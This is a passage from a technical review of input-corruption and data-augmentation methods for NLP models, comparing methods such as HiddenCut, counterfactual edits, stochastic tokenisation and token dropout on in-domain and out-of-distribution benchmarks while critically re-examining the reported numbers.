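For a model trained on food reviews, the full method reduced the gap between accuracy on those reviews and accuracy on IMDB from 19.2 to 10.9 points. It also made unfamiliar text easier to detect. In one test, the model trained on 25% of the classes in a set of Amazon reviews. The probability that it was more confident about a random review from those classes than about a random review from the others rose from 80.6% to 85.5% with both losses and keywords chosen by attention. With random words in place of the keywords, the first loss gave 80.5% and the second 81.5%, so the choice of words mattered. Accuracy on the training classes stayed at about 85%.

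MASKER can err in the opposite direction from Cutoff. If "loved" is a keyword, a copy reduced to "▢ ▢ loved ▢ ▢" still supports a positive label, but MASKER trains the model to answer 50%. Moon and colleagues argue that this does not hurt accuracy because such texts are unrealistic. That may be true of long articles, but real reviews include "Loved it!", which looks much like a text with its context removed.

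### Which words to remove

If the program could identify the decisive words, it could leave them unchanged, and nearly every copy would keep its label. The benefit depends on identifying the right words. In the earlier example with one genuine and one spurious cue, removing only the spurious cue gave the ideal classifier, while removing only the genuine cue gave the worst one. A program that protects whatever words a trained model relies on may protect a spurious cue such as "horror".

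HiddenCut takes the opposite approach and cuts the words that the model attends to most. Chen and colleagues compared attention with other ways of ranking words. "Gradient" ranks them by how strongly the loss responds to them, and GEM by how much new meaning they add to the sentence. LIME uses a separate linear classifier to estimate how much each word contributes to the label. For each ranking, they tested cuts that started at an important word and cuts that started elsewhere.

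| Ranking | SST-2, important words | SST-2, other words | QNLI, important words | QNLI, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95.8 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Gradient | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| GEM | 95.5 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| LIME | 95.2 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |

Random cuts scored 95.4 on SST-2 and 93.5 on QNLI, and the model without HiddenCut scored 94.8 and 92.8.

On SST-2's development set of only 872 sentences, attention-guided cuts beat random cuts by three or four sentences, and random cuts beat cuts outside the high-attention words by seven. QNLI's development set is about six times as large, but the corresponding leads are only 0.2 and 0.1 points. Cutting important words did better under three of the four rankings on both tasks. This is somewhat more persuasive than any single comparison, although all the scores come from the same two development sets.

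LIME gives weaker results than the other rankings. It estimates each word's effect on the label directly, so it may come closest to finding the words that decide the label. Chen and colleagues suggest another reason, that LIME's list of words stays fixed while the other rankings change as the model learns. LIME therefore misses any new word the model starts to depend on, which attention can pick out.

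High attention may show which words a model relies on too heavily more than which words determine the label. In "I would rate 8 stars out of 20", the ordinary RoBERTa model attended mostly to "8 stars" and predicted a positive review. After training with HiddenCut, the model spread its attention more evenly and predicted a negative review. Cutting "8 stars" during training makes the model use other words, whether or not "8 stars" determines the label.

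HiddenCut leaves traces of a removed word in other tokens' vectors, which might explain why cutting important words did not hurt performance. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, and a cut in one of the later ones removes little information that is found only in the affected word's vector.

Random spans gave almost exactly the same accuracy whether they were cut from the input or from the hidden states. Span cutoff, which cuts from the input, scored 95.4 on SST-2 and 93.4 on QNLI. Chen and colleagues do not report cutting high-attention spans from the input, which would be the informative test. If accuracy fell below that of random spans, it would show that HiddenCut can cut high-attention spans safely because the hidden states retain traces of them.

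### Counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation deliberately changes the label. A person or model edits a text just enough to make a different label correct, and the edited text enters the training set with that label. Kaushik and colleagues introduced the method with the rewritten film reviews described earlier and had people edit premises and hypotheses in SNLI.

The edits break the link between spurious cues and labels. Of the 100 horror reviews, 80 are negative and 20 are positive. Reversing the sentiment of each one adds 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, all still about horror films. The combined set has 100 of each, so genre no longer predicts sentiment. Random removal would have left the copies 80% negative.

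Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with two program-generated sets in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. The scores are average accuracies on data from other sources: SST-2, Amazon and Yelp reviews for sentiment, and MNLI for inference.

| Training data | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | Inference, BERT | Inference, RoBERTa |
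|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85.4 | 90.3 | 54.3 | 67.9 |
| With human edits | 88.4 | 91.6 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| With automatic edits, first set | 81.2 | 81.6 | – | – |
| With automatic edits, second set | 86.8 | 83.8 | – | – |

Human edits helped both models on both tasks, but automatic edits lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 6.5 points or more, possibly because the new labels were often wrong. If a program changes "loved" to "hated" in a review that also contains "laughed from start to finish", the edited review is not clearly negative.

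Edited texts also enlarge the training set, so a fair test has to compare them with the same number of ordinary examples. Fan and colleagues made this comparison and found that edited data usually still gave better results on text from other sources. For inference, Kaushik and colleagues compared two training sets of 8,300 examples, one with edits and one without. The set with edits gave lower accuracy on original SNLI pairs (73.5% against 77.8%) but higher accuracy on edited pairs (67.1% against 55.4%). Training on 500,000 unedited examples raised accuracy to 90.4% on original pairs but only to 64.3% on edited pairs, still below the smaller set with edits. However, editors made the edited test pairs in the same way as the edited training pairs, which favours the set with edits.

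Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why the gains can be smaller than hoped. Several features of a text may determine its label, but an editor can reverse the label by changing only a few of them. The unchanged features then appear with both labels, as the genre does, so the model learns to ignore them too.

Fan and colleagues call this myopia and measure it in a linear model with independent features. Let E, U and S be the sizes of the weights that an ordinary classifier gives to genuine features that editors change, genuine features that they leave alone, and spurious features. An ideal classifier would use the first two groups and ignore the third. The similarity of each trained classifier to the ideal one, where 1 is a perfect match, is

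without edits: 1/√(1 + S²/(E² + U²))

with edits: 1/√(1 + U²/E²).

If all three sizes are 1, the similarity is 0.82 without edits and 0.71 with them, so editing does harm. If U falls to 0.5, the similarity is 0.75 without edits and 0.89 with them, so editing helps. Fan and colleagues expect U to be larger in inference than in sentiment, because an inference can fail in more ways. In their own results, however, BERT and RoBERTa gained more from human edits in inference than in sentiment, which does not fit this pattern.

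Some errors by models trained with edits suggest that they focus too much on individual words. For example, one SST-2 review calls a film predictable but goes on to praise its style and depth. The model trained on originals predicted positive with 99% confidence, while the model trained with edits narrowly predicted negative. Editors had mostly swapped individual words, so the second model may have learned less about how "but" reverses the direction of a sentence.

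One response is to make the edits more varied. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely while keeping some resemblance to the original. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment accuracy in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

### Changing the tokens but not the text

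Stochastic tokenisation avoids introducing label errors because it keeps the text the same and varies only how the characters are split into tokens. Software normally splits a given text in one fixed way, called the canonical tokenisation. If "revolution" is a single token in the vocabulary, the model always receives it as one unit, although "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" would spell the same word.

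Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, started from StochasTok, an existing method that repeatedly replaces a randomly chosen token with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary. At 0.5 splits per token, a text of 20 tokens grows to 30. StochasTok cannot produce every possible split. For example, it cannot split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore designed Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all the ways of splitting the whole text that add a given number of tokens.

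A Llama model with 1 billion parameters was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which word contains a certain letter most often. The table shows the model's accuracy on canonical tokens and how much it changed when the questions were split into tokens at random.

| Fine-tuning | Splits per token | Accuracy, canonical | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
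| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2 | −0.6 |

The test has 500 questions, so the canonical scores are too close to rank, but the improvement on random splits is very large. When an attacker searched for the most damaging split, the canonical model's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while the best Uniform-K model kept 69.6%.

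Spelling questions are an extreme case, because the answer depends on the letters inside each token. On general knowledge and reasoning questions, a larger Llama model that had not been fine-tuned lost only 2 to 7 points when the questions were split at random.

In pretraining, the method made a model with 50 million parameters much worse at predicting canonical text, partly because the model had also learned to predict unusual splits. During fine-tuning, Steger and colleagues avoid this by using unusual splits only in the question and leaving the answer canonical.

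Splitting "horror" into smaller pieces leaves the word in the review, so a model that relies on a film's genre can continue to do so. This preserves the label completely, but does nothing to make the model use other evidence. On a benchmark of naturally varied text, such as spelling variants and abbreviations, the method raised the small pretrained model's accuracy from 29% to 41% on typing errors involving neighbouring keys, but lowered it from 59% to 41% on contractions and from 37.5% to 36.2% overall.

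## Results on out-of-distribution text

Researchers have tested whether training on corrupted copies improves accuracy on text unlike the training data, using challenge sets, reviews, questions and translations from new domains, and a benchmark chosen for its difficulty. The effects range from gains of a few percentage points to large losses.

### From GLUE to challenge sets

Corruption modestly improves RoBERTa-base on data from the same source as the training data. Chen and colleagues, who developed HiddenCut, report that the model averages 86.3 over eight GLUE tasks with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.0 with token or feature cutoff, 87.3 with span cutoff and 87.8 with HiddenCut. ALUM, an adversarial training method, averages 86.8.

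Most of the gain comes from small datasets. HiddenCut raises the eight scores by 12.5 points in total, and 9.8 of those points come from RTE, CoLA and MRPC (a paraphrase dataset), which each have fewer than 10,000 training examples. MNLI and QQP, with more than 360,000 each, improve by 0.6 and 0.1 points. The scores are slightly inflated because they come from the GLUE development sets, which Chen and colleagues used to choose HiddenCut's settings.

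They then tested the models trained on SST-2, QQP and MNLI on five challenge sets, without further training. The table uses the set sizes they reported, three of which differ from the usual sizes given earlier. They used only the first of Adversarial NLI's three rounds.

| Challenge set | Examples | RoBERTa-base | Span cutoff | HiddenCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, contrast set | 588 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
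| IMDB, counterfactual set | 733 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| PAWS-QQP | 669 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 1,000 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 32.8 |

Span cutoff changes accuracy by less than one point on every set, and by 0.5 points on average. HiddenCut raises accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 points, with an average of 2.7. On MNLI, span cutoff scored slightly higher than HiddenCut (88.4 against 88.2), so a developer choosing by MNLI accuracy would have picked the method that did worse on HANS.

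Four of the five sets are small. HiddenCut gets about 21 more question pairs right on PAWS-QQP and 16 more sentence pairs right on Adversarial NLI. Assuming the two models' scores are independent, the gains on these four sets are between 0.8 and 1.6 standard errors. The gain on HANS is about nine standard errors, but the set's 30,000 sentences come from fixed rules and many are nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than 30,000 independent sentences would. The best evidence for HiddenCut is that all five scores rose.

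The inference and paraphrase scores remain very low. HiddenCut scores 41.5% on PAWS-QQP, where answering "not a paraphrase" to every pair would score about 69%. On Adversarial NLI it scores 32.8%, about the same as guessing. Scores on HANS are higher, but in half of its examples word overlap leads to the correct answer. If each model labels nearly all of those correctly, accuracy on the other half is about 36% for the baseline, 37% for span cutoff and 42% for HiddenCut, which would mean that the models still rely on overlap most of the time.

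The two IMDB test sets differ from the training data in several ways. The models trained on single sentences from SST-2, while the tests use whole reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. HiddenCut might have helped with the edits, the longer texts or both. A score on the unedited versions of the same reviews would separate these effects.

### Reviews, inference and translation in new domains

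Unlike a challenge set, which targets a known weakness, a new domain changes the topic, style and vocabulary at once. Ng and colleagues tested SSMBA on new domains using nine datasets: four for sentiment, two for inference and three for translation. They usually trained a model on one domain, such as one category of Amazon product, and tested it on all the others. The sentiment models were recurrent and convolutional networks that started from random word embeddings, so they had no pretraining. The inference models were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-base.

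The table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy. CBERT also replaces words using a language model. UDA here means training on back-translated copies without a consistency loss.

| Augmentation | Sentiment, recurrent | Sentiment, convolutional | MNLI | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 67.6 | 80.6 | 43.8 |
| EDA | 63.6 | 65.7 | 80.3 | 42.8 |
| CBERT | 66.6 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 43.5 |
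| UDA | 66.5 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 42.9 |
| SSMBA | 67.3 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 43.8 |

SSMBA improved accuracy in three of the four columns and matched the baseline in the last. EDA, the only method in the table that deletes words, lowered accuracy in all four. The drop is surprising for the sentiment models because Wei and Zou reported gains from EDA with the same two kinds of network. One possible reason is that three of the four sentiment datasets use ratings from one to five stars as labels. Deleting "very" or replacing "good" with a near-synonym is more likely to change a star rating than to turn a positive review negative.

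EDA had mixed results on the fourth dataset, which pairs SST-2 with IMDB and has only two labels. It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on the film dataset used for training from 92.9% to 91.2%, but raised its accuracy on the other from 72.1% to 74.2%. It lowered both accuracies for the recurrent network.

SSMBA improved accuracy only slightly more on new domains than on familiar ones. On MNLI, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on genres the model had not trained on and by 1.4 points on the genre it had, so the gap between them shrank only from 3.7 to 3.3 points. For the sentiment models, the gap shrank by about 0.3 points. SSMBA therefore mostly provides a general improvement that carries over to new text, with little added resistance to changes of domain.

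The translation experiments included word dropout, which set the embeddings of random source words to zero and left the translation unchanged. This is close to applying token cutoff to the source only. A German-to-English model trained on medical texts scored 57.0 BLEU on medical texts but 10.2 on other material, such as subtitles and legal documents. Word dropout lowered the medical score to 56.3 and the other score by 0.1, though the latter still rounds to 10.2. In translation from German to Romansh, a language with about 40,000 native speakers, word dropout left the score on blog posts at 12.2 and lowered the in-domain score by 1.3. SSMBA raised the blog score to 14.7.

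On the German-to-English dataset where Cutoff gained about three points, word dropout reduced the score from 34.7 to 34.4. For Cutoff, Shen and colleagues removed tokens from both the source and the target, trained on the originals as well, and added a consistency loss. Any of these might explain the difference.

### Questions about unfamiliar text

Random removal is risky in extractive question answering because it can delete the answer, which is often a single name or date in a long passage. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, introduced SWEP, a milder corruption that multiplies every word's embedding by random noise and learns how much noise to apply to each word.

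For the word at position t, with embedding e_t, a small network reads the word's vector in context and outputs a mean μ_t and a spread σ_t. The program then calculates

z_t = μ_t + σ_t ⊙ ε, ẽ_t = e_t ⊙ z_t,

where ε is standard normal noise and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If μ_t were always 1 and σ_t constant, this would be a form of ordinary dropout with normally distributed noise. Half of the training objective is the usual loss on the intact text. The other half rewards the correct answer on the noisy text, with a KL penalty that pulls the noise towards a fixed distribution with a mean of 1. Without the penalty, the easiest way to keep the answer correct would be to reduce the noise to nothing.

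In one passage, SWEP's learned noise was weakest on "professor jerome green", a likely answer to a question. When Lee and colleagues converted the noisy embeddings back to the nearest words, they almost always got the original words. SWEP thus comes close to protecting decisive words automatically, although it removes much less than Cutoff.

Three models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, were tested on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, biomedical texts, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over these five sources.

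| Training | BERT-base | ELECTRA-small | T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.8 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Word dropout | 64.8 | 60.5 | 60.1 |
| SSMBA | 60.9 | 60.6 | 59.4 |
| Noise of fixed strength | 65.9 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| SWEP | 66.5 | 62.1 | 62.3 |

Word dropout, which zeroed about 10% of the tokens, gave no benefit on average and lowered T5's score by 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the removal of words critical for the answer. Part of the poor result could also come from the lack of intact examples, since their word dropout apparently replaced them, whereas Cutoff trains on both intact and corrupted text. When they removed the training loss on intact text from SWEP, ELECTRA's exact-match score fell by 2.5 to 2.7 points on each of three new sources. On two of them, it scored lower than with ordinary training.

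SSMBA, which had improved results on inference and sentiment tasks, lowered BERT's score by 3.9 points. It replaces words with plausible alternatives, and a plausible alternative to a name is usually a different name. In one example it changed "Hesburgh" to "Vanroth", leaving a question about Hesburgh with no answer in the passage. Lee and colleagues used a single corruption ratio of 0.25, while Ng and colleagues had tuned the ratio for each dataset, so a lower ratio might have lowered the score less.

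Noise of a fixed strength provided about two-thirds of SWEP's gain for BERT, half for ELECTRA and little for T5.

### Studies that found little benefit

Pretraining may already provide the benefits expected from augmentation. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested EDA and back-translation on six datasets with the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, chose the best on a validation set, retrained with 20 random seeds, and measured accuracy on separate test examples from the same source as the training data.

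The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for the better of the two methods. The first row comes from Wei and Zou, who tested only EDA and used a partly different group of datasets. Longpre and colleagues' full training sets had 3,900 to 8,700 examples.

| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no pretraining | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
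| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

RoBERTa and XLNet, which had more pretraining than BERT, gained almost nothing from augmentation, even though it had twice as many tuning runs because two methods were tried. Longpre and colleagues' significance tests also suggest little benefit but are hard to interpret. In 87% of RoBERTa's cases, they report rejecting the hypothesis that augmentation is better, but they found training without it significantly better in only 28%. The 87% probably refers to cases where augmentation had no significant advantage.

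One study examined which benefits of augmentation pretraining already provides. It collected film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only with augmentation but that RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with 116 in a random hundred. One review read "wanker goths are on the loose! run for your lives!" Augmentation and pretraining both seem to help with rare words and odd phrasing, so a pretrained model needs less augmentation.

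These results appear to conflict with those on GLUE, where Cutoff and HiddenCut improved the same RoBERTa-base model most on small datasets. The corruption differs, since EDA leaves no gap in the text and makes a fixed set of altered copies before training. The testing also differs, because Longpre and colleagues tuned every method equally and kept the test examples separate. Comparing Cutoff and EDA under those conditions would show which difference matters.

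Longpre and colleagues suggest that augmentation might still help pretrained models on new domains that the pretraining text did not cover, but they did not test this.

In Wang's experiments on matching questions, random edits helped only with large training sets, whether the five kinds of edit were used together or separately. On Chinese questions, all five together began to help at about 50,000 training pairs, while each kind alone began to help only at about 100,000. These tests were also in-distribution.

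### The BOSS benchmark

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that many earlier tests used data very close to the training distribution. They compared the average sentence embeddings of seven sentiment datasets. SST and IMDB had a similarity of 84.6, among the highest of any pair, on a scale where identical datasets score 100. A model trained on Amazon product reviews scored 92.7% on IMDB, slightly more than its 90.9% on held-out Amazon reviews, although IMDB is easier in one respect because it has no neutral class. SST and IMDB are the two film datasets that Ng and colleagues paired, and two of HiddenCut's challenge sets are drawn from IMDB.

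Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets from other sources. They chose test datasets that differed in meaning from the training data and that caused the largest drops in a trained model's accuracy. They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness, including EDA. They report using T5-base classifiers, but the baseline's sentiment scores are identical to those they give for the larger T5-large.

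| Task | Test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | EDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (in-distribution) | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Sentiment | DynaSent (sentences that mislead models) | 47.4 | 46.4 |
| Sentiment | SemEval (tweets) | 49.9 | 48.0 |
| Sentiment | SST (film reviews) | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Inference | MNLI (in-distribution) | 89.4 | 65.6 |
| Inference | Adversarial NLI | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Inference | ContractNLI (legal contracts) | 37.1 | 46.3 |
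| Inference | WANLI (pairs written by GPT-3) | 63.3 | 46.4 |

EDA made little difference on sentiment. On inference, it cut MNLI accuracy by almost 24 points, which is hard to accept as a typical effect. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, EDA reduced RoBERTa's in-distribution accuracy on MNLI by less than one point. The run with the 24-point drop may have failed for some other reason, such as poor settings.

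The apparent gain on ContractNLI is also doubtful. Two other models in the same paper both scored 46.29% on it without any training examples, a match that is unlikely unless both gave the same answer to nearly every pair. The model trained with EDA scored 46.25%, so it may have done much the same.

BOSS also includes toxicity detection, but EDA's four scores on that task match the baseline's to two decimal places. Two different training runs would almost never agree this closely, so the row is probably a copying error. The same baseline has different toxicity scores in another table of the paper. Only the sentiment results give a reasonably clean test of EDA, and they show no overall benefit. Yuan and colleagues conclude more broadly that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline. FreeLB, the adversarial method, did best of the five and improved more than half of the scores. Yuan and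 colleagues did not test Cutoff, HiddenCut or SSMBA.

In a later survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) turned this into a stronger claim about large models. They state that recent research found that simple methods such as EDA often reduce the performance of large language models on most tasks. They cite no study for that sentence, but BOSS is the likely source because they credit it with evaluating these methods when they introduce the group.

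BOSS does not support the claim. Yuan and colleagues used EDA only to train T5 classifiers, which have well under a billion parameters. They also tested larger models, including LLaMA and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but without augmentation. Of the 12 EDA scores they report, five are lower than the baseline's, three are higher and four are the suspicious copies.

Those larger models did much better on some of the new data than any robustness method. With a few Amazon reviews as examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77.2% on DynaSent, compared with 47.4% for the fine-tuned T5. On MNLI, where it had plenty of training data, T5 scored 89.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 68.1%. Yuan and colleagues warn that the large models' pretraining data may have included some of the test data. Even so, in 2023 a developer whose model had to handle unfamiliar reviews stood to gain far more from using a larger model than from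 training on corrupted copies.

The more recent evidence on generative models covered here comes only from small ones. In the 2025 tests by Xu and colleagues described earlier, masking 10% of tokens during fine-tuning improved the performance of two models of about one billion parameters or fewer on a language pair they had not trained on.

### How far one test predicts another

A method that improves accuracy on HANS may not improve it on tweets or contracts. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether scores on different OOD test sets rise and fall together. They fine-tuned generative models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on small samples of MNLI or SNLI. At several points in each run, they measured accuracy on seven other inference datasets.

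Two OOD scores will usually rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts accuracy on test set d from in-distribution accuracy, and kept only the residual:

residual = accuracy on d − f_d(in-distribution accuracy).

Suppose models with 80% in-distribution accuracy typically score 60% on HANS and 50% on Adversarial NLI. A checkpoint with that accuracy that scores 64% and 47% has residuals of +4 and −3 points. The correlation between the two residuals across many checkpoints indicates whether a model that scores higher than expected on one test also tends to on the other.

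Correlations between scores on different test sets followed no general pattern. The same pair of test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Generalisation can also be uneven across test sets. The largest OPT model, trained on 128 examples from SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

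This limits how far HiddenCut's results on three inference and paraphrase sets can be generalised to other sets. But the study compared checkpoints within training runs and tested no augmentation, so it does not show that a method's gains fail to carry over. For models trained on 128 MNLI examples, it also reported variation of 2 to 8 points on HANS over three runs. Scores may vary less for models trained on all of MNLI, but a gain of 3.4 points on HANS would be more convincing if it held over several runs.

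Higher in-distribution accuracy can also come with lower accuracy on new data. When Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time and the amount of data, accuracy on new sentiment data rose steadily with accuracy on the training distribution. For inference, accuracy on Adversarial NLI first fell and then rose as accuracy on MNLI improved. They suggest that the models first learned shortcuts such as word overlap and only later learned the task. An augmentation that slows training could therefore help or hurt on new data, depending on how far the model has progressed when training stops.

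### Ignoring edits that change the answer

Most of these tests ask whether a model copes with unfamiliar text. Training on corrupted copies could also cause the opposite error, in which a model gives the same answer after an edit that should have changed it. Let f(x) be the correct label of a text x, as before, let g(x) be the model's prediction, and let x′ be an edited version of x. A model that was right about x can then go wrong in two ways:

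- It is too sensitive if f(x′) = f(x) but g(x′) ≠ g(x).
- It is too invariant if f(x′) ≠ f(x) but g(x′) = g(x).

A classifier can be too sensitive to changes that should not affect the label, such as a typing error, or not sensitive enough to changes that should, such as adding "not" to "The film is good".

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues described the second mistake in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They could replace the content that determined an image's class without changing the network's internal activations. They traced the problem partly to cross-entropy, which does not reward a model for using further evidence once it has enough to predict the label. Zhang and Bottou's example of redundant features illustrates the same point. By this argument, removing inputs at random could reduce excessive invariance by making the model use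 more of the evidence.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found a reason to expect the reverse in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They studied image classifiers trained to keep their predictions under any sufficiently small change to the pixels. Some of these changes altered what people saw in the image, but the classifiers kept their old predictions. Training them not to change a prediction wrongly had made them more likely to keep one wrongly. Input corruption carries the same risk when it removes a decisive word, as in the earlier example of a consistency loss that trains a model to ignore "not".

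Large language models can make this error too. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited the descriptions of 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode in up to ten cumulative steps. One series of edits deleted words at random. Another changed a single word at each step to alter the task, for example from "max" to "min". A third replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms. Six models wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran these against the tests for the original problems, so a program that passed had solved the original problem.

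After the edits meant to change the task, 54% of programs failed the original tests, which Ismailov and Asanova count as adapting to the new wording. The other 46% still solved the original problem. These figures cover only three of the six models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save money, the researchers tested the three reasoning models only on versions in which a neutral word replaced the function's descriptive name. Hiding that name made models more likely to abandon the old solution, and the share of programs that passed the original tests fell to 34%.

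A program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem, because it may just be wrong. About 8 to 15% of the problems went unsolved before any editing, so the edits account for roughly 39 to 46 of the 54 points. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models tested, chose the altered words. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may still have been compatible with the old tests, in which case keeping the old program was correct.

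The deletion result is easier to misread. They report that 85% of programs still passed after the descriptions had lost 90% of their words. But their method deletes 10% of the *remaining* words at each step, and ten such steps leave

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the text. Losing 90% would take 22 steps. Either the description of the method or the stated loss is wrong. The models also kept the function's name and the starting code, from which an experienced programmer could often guess the task. Without the name, the median share that passed after the heaviest deletion dropped to 65%.

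Memorisation may explain much of both results. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, and a model that recognises a problem from a few words can reproduce the standard answer. Distinguishing memorisation from a general insensitivity to small edits would require new, unpublished problems. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Ismailov and Asanova did not examine how the models were trained, so their study does not show that augmentation caused the error. The classifier experiments provide some indirect evidence on this question. The edits in the two IMDB challenge sets change the correct label, so a model that ignored them would do badly. HiddenCut raised accuracy on both sets, and also on PAWS-QQP, where swapping words often changes a question's meaning. In these tests at least, corruption does not seem to have made the model less sensitive to edits that change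 the correct label.

Wang's results on matching questions are less reassuring. If random edits taught a model to overlook differences in meaning, it would judge more pairs to be equivalent. Half the test pairs really match, so the share the models judged equivalent can be calculated from their average precision and recall. With 50,000 English training pairs, augmentation raised this share from about 52% to 55%. The share also rose with 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, but it fell with 150,000 and barely changed with the full training set. On Chinese questions, it fell at all five training sizes, for example from 65% to 60% with 10,000 pairs, so the effect seems to depend on the data as much as on the method.

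The same change in a model can also help on some examples and hurt on others. In MNLI, hypotheses containing "not" are often contradictions, and models learn to use the word as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. Longpre and colleagues suggest that augmentation may have helped BERT on MNLI by spreading such cues more evenly across the labels. A model that relies less on "not" would wrongly predict some contradictions less often, but it would also miss some real ones.

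Contrast sets could directly measure whether training on corrupted text makes a model too invariant, because each edited text has a different label from its original. Researchers could train one model with corrupted copies and one without, then select the pairs whose original both models classify correctly. If corruption causes too much invariance, the model trained with it would give the old label to a larger share of the edited texts.

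## Corrupting the input when training generative language models

A generative model learns to predict the next token, so its labels are the tokens of the text itself, and a text of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 labels. Token dropout hides random input tokens from the model during training but leaves all the labels unchanged.

### The next token as the label

For a text x₁, …, x_L, ordinary pretraining minimises

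−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

With corruption, the program changes the input to x̃ and keeps the true text as the target:

−Σ log p(x_t | x̃₁, …, x̃_{t−1}).

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with letters. The model learns to predict B, C and D from the input A B C. If the program hides B, the input becomes A ▢ C, but the targets are still B, C and D. The model then has to predict C from A and a gap. BERT, by contrast, can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it.

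Removing a decisive word from a text can make its sentiment label false. In next-token prediction, the target stays correct because it is the token that followed in the original text, but removing words from the input can make it unpredictable. For example, if "France" is hidden in "The capital of France is Paris", the sentence could end with any capital, so the model can't learn France's capital from this example. If nearly all the input is hidden, the model can do little better than predict each word according to its frequency in the language.

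The harm from hiding a token depends on how predictable that token was. Its entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures this uncertainty, where p is each possible token's probability given the preceding text. Hiding the token raises the lowest achievable total loss on later tokens by at most H on average. If one word has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has 1%, H is 0.06, so hiding the word barely raises the loss. If 100 names are equally likely, H is 4.6, and the later text can become much harder to predict.

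A program can also replace a token with a random one, which leaves no visible gap. The model then has to judge which tokens to trust. Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the program replaces 15% of them. If the context gives a token probability q, the chance that it is genuine is

0.85q / (0.85q + 0.15/100,000).

This is 99.8% when q is one in a thousand, but only 36% when q is one in a million. Most random replacements are easy to recognise, but training this way may also lead a model to rely less on genuine rare words.

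### Scarce text and repeated epochs

When text is plentiful, developers can train a large model on most of it only once, so the model has little opportunity to memorise it and corruption offers little benefit. But computing power has grown faster than the supply of text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that public text written by people could run out by 2028. A developer with computing power to spare can train on the same text for many epochs (passes through the data), but the model learns less from each additional pass.

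Prabhudesai and colleagues describe this loss of value with a formula from earlier work. If U is the number of unique tokens and E the number of epochs, the repeated data are worth

D′ = U + U R (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

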